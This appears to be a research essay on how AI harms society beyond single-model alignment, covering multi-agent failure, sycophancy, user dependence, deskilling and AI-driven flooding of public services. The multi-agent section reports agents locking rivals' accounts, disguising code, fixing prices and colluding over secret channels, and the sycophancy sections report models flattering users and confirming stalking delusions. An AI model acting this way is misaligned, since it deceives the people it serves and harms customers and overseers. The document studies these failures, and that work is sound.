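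Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models mostly did not. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in groups. GPT-5-Mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organisations barely functioned. Claude's constitution is also an odd standard for OpenAI's models, and when the researchers graded them against OpenAI's own specification, a gap appeared in only some scenarios. The results therefore show that groups of some models behave worse on some tasks. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may differ in size for the models companies use now.

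### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The agents in these organisations shared a goal and an owner, but many agents will interact with others that work for someone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Each rule is sensible, but the two are incompatible, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

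Agents can also coordinate badly by failing to share what they know. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in a hiring decision. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive evidence was split among the agents. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models only 17–36% of the time.

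*Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals end up with a worse result than they could have reached by cooperating. Hammond and colleagues count the overuse of shared resources as conflict. In one run at Anthropic, agents competing for space in a job queue sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. They locked one another's accounts, shut down competing programs and disguised their own code. With most of the older models, these conflicts usually ended by force or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out.

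*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Each agent did what its owner had asked, at customers' expense.

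*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) uses "collusion" more broadly, to mean a few members of a cooperative team pursuing their own aim at the team's expense. The researchers gave pairs of agents a secret channel without suggesting a use for it, and most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude. Some of the evidence is mild. In one quoted message, an agent only claims a task that suits its skills and proposes to avoid duplicating work. Agents also often planned to collude without acting on the plan, so reading their messages alone would exaggerate the harm.

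By the two-way test, collusion over prices would persist under perfect alignment unless the alignment target forbade price-fixing. Even then, agents that match public prices without communicating could be hard to catch. Conflict can also persist because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning each agent with its own user doesn't stop users with different interests from fighting.

### When agents follow the majority

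Groups can also go wrong without a dispute or a secret plan, because agents copy one another. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 copies of a model in a group and gave each one of two opposing opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it what the others thought, and asked which opinion it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, almost all the results fitted one formula. Let m be the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. The chance that an agent chooses the first is

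P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agents conform, and h measures their own leaning towards the first opinion.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, m is zero and an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the chance drops to 8%. Every agent is under the same pressure, so the group stays stuck, with about 94% of agents holding an opinion that most would have rejected in a balanced group. If h rises to 0.3, the agents' own leaning is strong enough to move the majority to the first opinion.

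De Marzo and colleagues found that groups could get stuck in this way on about 30% of the opinion pairs for ChatGPT and 60% for Google's Gemini. Outsiders can also push a group into the wrong state. In one run, 35 agents with a fixed opinion joined a group of 50 and reversed the group's opinion, which did not change back after they left. That is a large number of intruders, but they might go unnoticed on a shared online forum. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that groups of 24 agents sometimes agreed on a word that their members had initially disfavoured, or developed a preference when the members had none.

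In these experiments, De Marzo and colleagues use a weak sense of "aligned", in which an agent is aligned if it follows its own default opinion, whether or not that opinion is right. If a developer wanted agents to keep to the evidence whatever others think, an agent that gave in to the majority would itself be failing.

### Whether alignment is sufficient

Großmann uses several of these experiments in a wider argument that aligning each model would not make society safe. He supposes that an AI system meets a target everyone accepts, then looks at how harm could still follow.

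Großmann describes three routes to harm. The first is feedback. When a system sends more police to an area, they record more crime there, which can lead the system to send still more police, even if the records are accurate wherever police are present. The second is individually permissible help that removes the last obstacle to a crime. A small group of hackers who might give up on an unfamiliar computer system could succeed if an AI explains how it works and helps them read its logs. The third is through groups. Großmann argues that if a safety guarantee for one agent does not carry over to a team, developers must establish it again for the team, and again when the team interacts with other people and institutions.

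He concedes that the group experiments use different notions of alignment and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned at the start. Opus 4.1 clearly wasn't, since its ethics score averaged only 5.75 out of 7 when a single agent went along with a consultancy request. The experiments therefore show that good behaviour by one agent may not carry over to a group. The argument that *perfectly* aligned agents can do harm together rests on reasoning and simpler examples, such as the incompatible driving rules. It is sound if the alignment target covers only an agent's own conduct, but we can't infer from it how often such harm will occur.

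Better training may help, as the smaller gaps with Opus 4.5 and the truces with Mythos 5 suggest. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models become more capable, but they are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which may worsen because more capable agents are also better at fighting and fixing prices. Training against one failure can also encourage another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to follow their peers in the Hugging Face incident. Claude began to lie and form cartels in a simulated market when Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents and run a business, and it stopped when Anthropic removed that training.

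Another reply is to align the group itself, by setting a target for the whole team and testing the team against it. Großmann agrees that this is an important extension, but says it only shifts the problem, because an aligned team must still deal with everyone outside it. This seems too pessimistic about teams with one owner. The owner can test both the individual agents and the whole team, as engineers test both the bolts and the bridge. A consultancy could also give every agent the full brief, let any agent stop a proposal, and score finished proposals against the consultancy's rules. Shen and colleagues leave such remedies to future research, so how well they work is unknown.

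His objection is stronger when the agents have different owners. No one can retrain all the sellers' agents in a market, and the sellers and their customers would not agree on a target for the group. A shopkeeper can test three agents together before trusting them with the bank account, but can't test them with every agent they will later trade with.

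## What happens to people who rely on AI assistants

Using an AI assistant every day can change the person as well as their work. If a sycophantic AI tutor praises a wrong proof, the pupil comes away believing something false, and better training could fix that. But a tutor that correctly solves every problem the pupil brings may leave the pupil unable to solve one alone, and making the tutor better at answering would not help.

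### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how that April's GPT-4o update went wrong. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including changes to memory and the freshness of the data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

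For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the company's pre-release tests was designed to measure sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

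OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) gives the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users rate the model well.

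This was an alignment failure by the two-way test. OpenAI's published specification already discouraged sycophancy, so a model that met it would not have flattered anyone. A more cautious rollout would have helped less than one might expect, because OpenAI first tried the update on a few users and measured whether they liked the answers, which they did. A longer trial of the same kind could have made the update look even better.

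### How memory could harden beliefs

Sycophancy may do more harm when an assistant remembers its user. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the term *belief reinforcement* for how personalised conversations can harden a person's existing views. Because the conversations are private, nobody else is present to challenge those views.

Agreement is persuasive if the user mistakes it for evidence. In probability theory, the odds that a belief is true should change as follows when an assistant agrees with it:

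new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose a user is 60% sure that a colleague is plotting against them, and thinks the assistant is three times as likely to agree if the plot is real as if it isn't. After the assistant agrees once, the user will be 82% sure. After it agrees three times, they will be 98% sure if they treat each agreement as independent evidence. But if the assistant agrees with everybody, it is just as likely to agree when there is no plot, so the user should still be only 60% sure.

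In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) tested whether models become more agreeable when they know more about a user. They collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and gave them to models as context. With this context, models tended to agree too readily more often. User profiles like those an assistant's memory stores had the largest effect, increasing sycophancy by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more sycophantic when the added context was synthetic and unrelated to the user, so personal knowledge is not the only cause. Jain and Park separately found that models reflected a user's point of view more only when they could infer that view from the context.

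The study's sample is small, and it measured what models wrote rather than what people came to believe. OpenAI's evidence is even weaker. The company has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

An honest model would not agree with a user's false beliefs, however much it remembered about the user. Reflecting a user's viewpoint is harder to classify, because someone who asks for advice that suits their religion wants the model to take that religion into account. The provider could also change how the assistant is deployed, for example by letting it remember a user's diet but not their theories about colleagues.

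### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm to users in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts seldom show what users did next, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for these harms. To protect privacy, they had one Claude model filter out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rate the rest from "none" to "severe".

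About 1,100 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In some, users believed intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them the evidence confirmed it. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some of the latter sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

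About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of use. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found for severe cases, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could seriously distort someone's beliefs.

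In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, though users who had acted against their values were less pleased. OpenAI had added this kind of rating to its training signals. The researchers also used Anthropic's own scoring method to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. This did not much change how often such replies appeared.

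The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. The cause is unclear. Newer models may have behaved worse, users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The rates are rough. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, confusing "moderate" with "severe" still counts as within one level. If the model wrongly marked just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for most of the 0.076%. But someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot, so the figures for actual harm are probably too low. Other companies' models and users may also differ from Anthropic's.

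Most of the potential to distort beliefs came from sycophantic agreement and little from invented facts, so a model that met a target of honesty would remove much of it. Scripted messages are different because a model that perfectly met a target of helping as asked would still write a good break-up text for a user to send. Sharma and colleagues would prefer a target that includes helping users work out their own values. A provider could also leave the model unchanged and have the app ask for the user's own draft first.

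### Loneliness and dependence

People can come to depend on a chatbot emotionally even if it never misleads them. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Each group had one of three ways of talking to it (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free).

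People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person started on these measures. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to a chatbot more. In that case, limiting their use would not make them less lonely. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with others. The trial had no group that used no chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused either change.

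The trial randomly assigned participants a voice or text chatbot. After adjusting for daily use, people with a voice chatbot ended up less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. This tiny advantage faded among heavy users. People with voice chatbots also talked for longer, and adjusting for a difference that the assignment itself caused can bias the comparison. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

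There is also evidence that chatbots can help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on most days less lonely than a comparison group. These results include only people who completed all seven days. Loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, perhaps because daily check-ins from researchers felt caring. A November 2026 Stanford review of AI in education by Walker, Fesler and colleagues describes a longer trial. After six weeks with Flourish, an AI well-being app, American students were less lonely and more resilient than students without it, but their depression, anxiety and stress did not improve significantly.

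People could still become dependent on a perfectly aligned assistant, since a patient, honest and always available companion might be easier to depend on than a flawed one. Alignment would prevent this only if the assistant's goals included encouraging people to see their friends. Limiting how long people can use the assistant is the obvious change to deployment, but Fang and colleagues' results can't show whether it would work.

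### Doctors with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform when the tool is off. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some from the three months before the centres introduced the tool and some from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

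The researchers suspect that doctors came to rely on the tool and searched less carefully without it. But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture, and busier doctors may have hurried. Even with the tool on, detection was only 25.3%, lower than before the tool arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either doctors were searching so much less carefully that the tool couldn't make up for it, or something else had lowered detection.

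*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that AI had eroded doctors' skills. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested this by following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

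| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish rates count adenomas and the Norwegian rates count polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row are comparable. In Norway, the tool helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

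Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Their trial could also have missed a loss, because the inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last one. Detection without AI also held up in a three-year study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the results reassuring, but ordinary practice over the three years could again have hidden a decline.

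If the Polish explanation is correct, a perfect detector would not solve the problem. Doctors would have even more reason to trust it, and would still have to work without it whenever it was off. A clinic could keep the detector on all the time, or schedule regular practice without it. Pedersen and colleagues would give it mainly to trainees, who benefited most.

Losing a skill does not always matter. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who have satellite navigation lose little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas without AI is in a worse position, because the AI tool may fail during an examination and somebody has to notice what it misses.

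### Pupils who lose their tutor

Pupils who rely on AI assistants may never acquire a skill. In an experiment first described in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics practice. One group had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. Another had a version that gave hints instead of answers and used guidance from teachers. A third had only traditional resources such as the textbook, Knowledge at Wharton reports.

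During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The hints and teachers' guidance largely removed this harm. The researchers think pupils had used the plain chatbot as a crutch.

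Random assignment makes this study stronger causal evidence than the Polish comparison, but it covers only one school and four 90-minute sessions. It shows that pupils learned less while they had the chatbot, not that they lost skills they already had. The study also comes close to a real-life version of the second half of the two-way test, because both chatbots used the same model and different instructions removed most of the harm. Making the plain chatbot more accurate would not have made it any harder for pupils to copy.

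### When AI helps people learn

The Stanford review includes this result alongside others that conflict with it. Walker and colleagues keep a collection of research on AI in education, which held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. Only 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect. Many of the others set out only to describe how people use AI or to review earlier work. The team used a language model to screen papers before people read the most promising ones, so they may have missed some good studies. Most of the collection has not been peer reviewed, and much of the evidence on students comes from universities rather than schools.

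AI appears more likely to help students when they use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use has consistent effects. In one experiment, Brazilian students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. The difference in study time alone could explain the result.

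Another study used 3.2 million records from an American mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on written problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, their odds of answering the written problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. Nobody observed the students using ChatGPT, but factors that affected both kinds of problem equally could not explain the difference.

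Guided use of AI has improved learning. In a trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, some used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. They worked in pairs towards objectives their teachers set, and discussed the work as a class. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already strong gained more. Google helped to run the study, and the pair work and discussion may have contributed to the gain. In the United States, 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with AI or with traditional resources, and those with AI knew more both immediately and a week later, when tested without it. Students who mainly asked for explanations kept more of their gains than those who had it draft their essays. But the students chose how to use it, so the more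 diligent ones may have chosen explanations.

AI tutors that give hints do not always help students learn more. Adding an AI tutor with hints and explanations to a mathematics platform did not improve learning overall among nearly 7,000 American pupils. In another experiment, college students who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better than those whose chatbot first offered encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues suggest that the Turkish tutor may have worked because teachers supplied its guidance, whereas the AI generated the hints in the college experiment.

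Teachers can also rely on AI too much or use it well. In another Turkish experiment, some of the 193 teachers received a general-purpose assistant. They mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they hardly revised. Their pupils became less motivated, and pupils of the weaker teachers got lower scores. In the United States, an AI tool instead suggested what human tutors might say next during a session. The tutors' pupils mastered more of the material, and pupils of the weaker tutors gained most.

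By the two-way test, most of these differences come from the rollout. A flawless chatbot that answers every question would still let students skip the thinking, unless its target were to make them learn. Even then, its developer would need to know which kind of help works, and experiments have produced conflicting results. Walker and colleagues advise schools to check whether students do better on later independent work. A school with an AI mathematics tutor could introduce it in some classes a term before the others, then give all the classes the same test without the tutor.

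## What cheap AI text does to institutions and public debate

AI assistants also affect people who don't use them, such as the officials who read what users send. An appeal, a job application or a comment on a planned law used to take hours to write. That effort limited how many arrived, and readers could learn something about the sender from it. With a chatbot, the same text takes minutes, so submissions can overwhelm an institution even if every one is honest and permitted.

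### What the effort of writing used to do

Suppose a tenant has a 40% chance of winning £200 by appealing against a benefits decision, so the appeal is worth £80 on average. If writing it takes a day that the tenant values at £100, the tenant will not appeal. If a chatbot cuts that cost to £5, the appeal becomes worth sending, but so does one with a 5% chance of success, which is worth £10 on average and which the effort of writing would also have deterred.

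Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use similar reasoning to predict that requests to governments will rise as AI makes them easier to make, although individuals rarely calculate so carefully. They call a surge in requests *agentic flooding* if AI causes it and it strains a public service. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the result as a congestion game, in which each person gains by submitting more requests but slows everybody down, as in rush-hour traffic, because they all compete for the same officials' attention.

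Length, polish and coherence were also imperfect signs that someone had worked on a text, as Fahn and Li point out, and AI can now supply all three without that work. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* summarises a study of 5 million cover letters on a freelancing website. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 51%, but the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and getting a callback fell by 51%. Employers relied more on applicants' previous work instead, which does little to help newcomers who write good letters.

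### A queue near its limit

Suppose an agency can handle 1,000 letters a week. Letters arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time that a letter spends in the office, in weeks, is

average time = 1 ÷ (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals)

The table converts this into working time, for a 40-hour week.

| Letters per week | Spare capacity | Average time in the office |
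|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 12 minutes |
| 950 | 50 | 48 minutes |
| 990 | 10 | 4 hours |
| 1,100 | None | Grows without limit |

When the number of letters rises from 800 to 950 a week, an increase of only 19%, each letter stays in the office four times as long. Letters sometimes arrive in bunches, and staff need quiet periods to catch up, which become rarer as the office gets busier. At 1,100 letters a week, staff never catch up. The backlog grows by about 100 letters a week and reaches about 5,200 after a year.

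Longer letters have the same effect because they reduce capacity. If each one takes 10% more time to read, the office can handle only about 909 a week, and the 950 it used to manage are now too many. Real offices can work overtime or deal with urgent cases first, so their waiting times will differ from these, but they also slow down sharply near capacity.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

Some of the best figures come from US federal courts. People without lawyers took part in an average of 23,210 new civil cases a year in fiscal years 2005 to 2022, excluding prisoners' cases. The number was 41,490 in 2025, according to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 for 2026 by May. The share of civil cases in which someone had no lawyer was about 11% for two decades and reached 16.8% in 2025.

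The growth was mostly in cases where writing a clear account of the facts is much of the work, such as civil rights complaints. Patent cases and other specialised disputes hardly changed. Cases did not take longer to finish, but by the second quarter of 2025 the courts were recording 158% more filings, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of these cases than before AI.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt has grown, and people in debt get sued and can't afford lawyers. Federal agencies also cut back enforcement in 2025, which left more people to sue for themselves. The debt explanation fits poorly because nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. Weaker enforcement may explain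 part of the jump in 2025, but the share had already risen to 14.5% in fiscal 2024. A second study, *The New Pro Se*, also found a large rise in plaintiffs without lawyers, which remained after adjusting for earlier trends.

Georgetown Law's doubts about AI detectors are better founded. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 18% of the complaints they sampled from early 2026. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a detector that flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Californian complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own estimate against filings with invented citations, because they could be confident that these involved AI. They found signs of AI in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026.

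### Surges in other public services

Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for similar surges and found 84 across 11 of them. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. In *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, Сизов (2026) reports that complaints to Britain's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025.

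The 84 cases can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. The researchers included a surge only if an official or another reputable source had blamed AI, and officials may blame AI wrongly or fail to notice it. The collection is more useful as a record of what governments did. They introduced AI tools in 25% of cases and made it harder to submit in 17%. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked comments on an energy plan from some internet addresses. Governments redesigned the service in 15% of cases, though only in small ways.

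### What happened when AI reports got better

As AI text improved, people used it to send software projects plausible reports of security flaws that did not exist. curl, a free program for transferring data with perhaps 30 billion installations, used to pay people who reported security flaws. More than 15% of reports had identified a real flaw, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5% as the false reports came in. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but according to LWN they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

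From March the reports were good. Almost all of them still used AI, but 15–16% identified real security flaws and many others found ordinary bugs, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). They also arrived about twice as fast as in 2025. In the time the team used to receive 100 reports, with fewer than 5 real flaws, it now received 200, with about 31 real flaws and 169 other reports to check. In daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure*, Stenberg describes spending almost all his days on the reports and worrying about his colleagues' health.

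Better AI may not be the whole explanation, since ending the payments may have driven away some careless reporters. Still, this case closely resembles the first half of the two-way test. If honesty is the alignment target, a model that invents a flaw is misaligned, and perfect alignment would end such reports. Accurate reports would continue, and they are harder to ignore. They are also valuable, because they let curl fix flaws that criminals might otherwise have found first.

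### Checking costs more than writing

curl's difficulty is one case of a wider *verification gap*: producing a plausible claim has become much cheaper than checking it. In January 2024, robocalls with a fake voice of President Biden reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and told them to save their vote for November. Investigators in several states then had to trace the source. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that even a crude fake imposes such costs. Someone must find its variants, establish where it came from, and get a correction to the same audience in time.

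When nobody can check most items, platforms rank them by signals such as clicks and repetition, which are easy to manipulate. A false claim can then spread widely before its correction does. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some public agencies answered hoaxes within minutes with accurate and funny posts. Institutions can change how they communicate in this way without any change to a model.

For honest material, the gap between the effort of producing text and the effort of checking it does not depend on the model's alignment. A newsroom that receives 500 truthful press releases still has to find out which ones matter. But AI may also reduce the effort of checking, which could narrow the gap.

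### Whether ideas are becoming more alike

People who use the same few models may also start to make the same arguments, because training for safe, pleasing answers tends to remove unusual ones. This can happen even while the models reinforce people's existing beliefs, since people may hold different opinions but defend them in the same terms.

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* uses Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting, to explain the danger of many people relying on one model. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they all ask one model that is right 90% of the time and vote as it advises. Each voter is right more often, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. The group gains only if the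 model is right more than about 98% of the time. Real voters are not fully independent, because they share newspapers and friends, so the actual loss would be smaller.

There is evidence that AI text is less varied than human text. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models could imitate many styles but produced a narrower range of ideas than people did. In another experiment, people who wrote with a model whose text favoured one opinion moved towards that opinion. A study of more than 40,000 news articles found that style was becoming more uniform, especially in local media, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026).

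There are also reasons to doubt that AI text narrows public debate. Uniform style does not prove uniform thought. Models reflect the ideologies of their different makers, so someone who consults several may meet more disagreement than someone who reads one newspaper. Companies that want AI to make discoveries have a reason to train for variety, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect this pressure to be weak in government and legal work, where people prefer safe wording. AI also makes writing easier, which brings in people who previously wrote nothing. Public debate could therefore include more people, each with a less distinctive voice. None of these studies measures the net effect on the range of arguments the public hears.

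This narrowing can come from successful alignment, if the developer's target rewards cautious, uniform answers, or from failed alignment, if the target asks for a range of serious views. Even if a model gave everyone the same excellent summary, they would all miss whatever it left out. Agencies could reduce these shared omissions by comparing several models' answers, and people could help by writing down their own views before asking a model.

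### Decisions that nobody can check

An overloaded agency may let AI make decisions as well as sort letters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give three reasons why people might then be unable to hold it to account.

A model's explanation of a decision may not describe how the model reached it. Officials can also hide their reasons, but a court can question them under oath and punish them for lying.

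The volume of decisions also makes them hard to review. Suppose the system decides a million cases a year and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every case would require about 200 full-time staff. One person could review a random thousand in about two months and estimate roughly how often the system errs, but a particular tenant still wouldn't know whether it had erred in their case.

Finally, trade secrets or contracts may prevent auditors from examining the model at all.

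Better alignment would help with the explanations if auditors could confirm that a model was honest about its reasons. It would not add reviewers or open a supplier's records, but agencies can do both. They can also require a log of what the system read and which version made each decision. AI has one advantage over an official. An auditor can run the same case again with only the applicant's name or address changed and see whether the result changes, whereas an official would remember the first version.

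### Whose values a government buys

When a government buys a model, the developer's document on how the model should behave influences which requests the model refuses and which policy options it presents as reasonable. The people who write that document are unelected and, for most countries, work abroad. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the power this creates to the power of controlling the SWIFT payment network. However, a government may not notice that its advisers' software favours certain answers, whereas it would know if its country were cut off from SWIFT.

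This problem comes from aligning the model to the developer's document, and it shrinks if the buyer decides what the model is aligned to. That makes it largely a matter of procurement. Governments can add their own instructions, retrain the model or buy from several suppliers. They can also run an open-weight model themselves, though they would still need scarce chips and skilled staff.

In some experiments, representative groups of citizens have helped write a model's principles. The resulting models did about as well on safety as models following the developer's own principles, and showed less bias. Each country could hold its own exercise, and different countries could arrive at different principles. It is unclear how much developers' defaults have changed any government's decisions so far. Their influence is probably greatest where officials lack the skill or authority to change those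 defaults.

### Letting institutions use AI too

*Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue AI's design is fundamentally incompatible with civic institutions. The surges so far support a milder view. Schmitz and colleagues found moderate strain and consider a collapse of services unlikely because governments have ways to respond.

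Institutions can use AI to help with the reading. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, using debt cases that a court decides without a defence because the defendant never replied. Of 188 cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor, 4% had defects serious enough that the court should not have ruled that way. For checks that required long searches through documents, AI assistance cut reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%.

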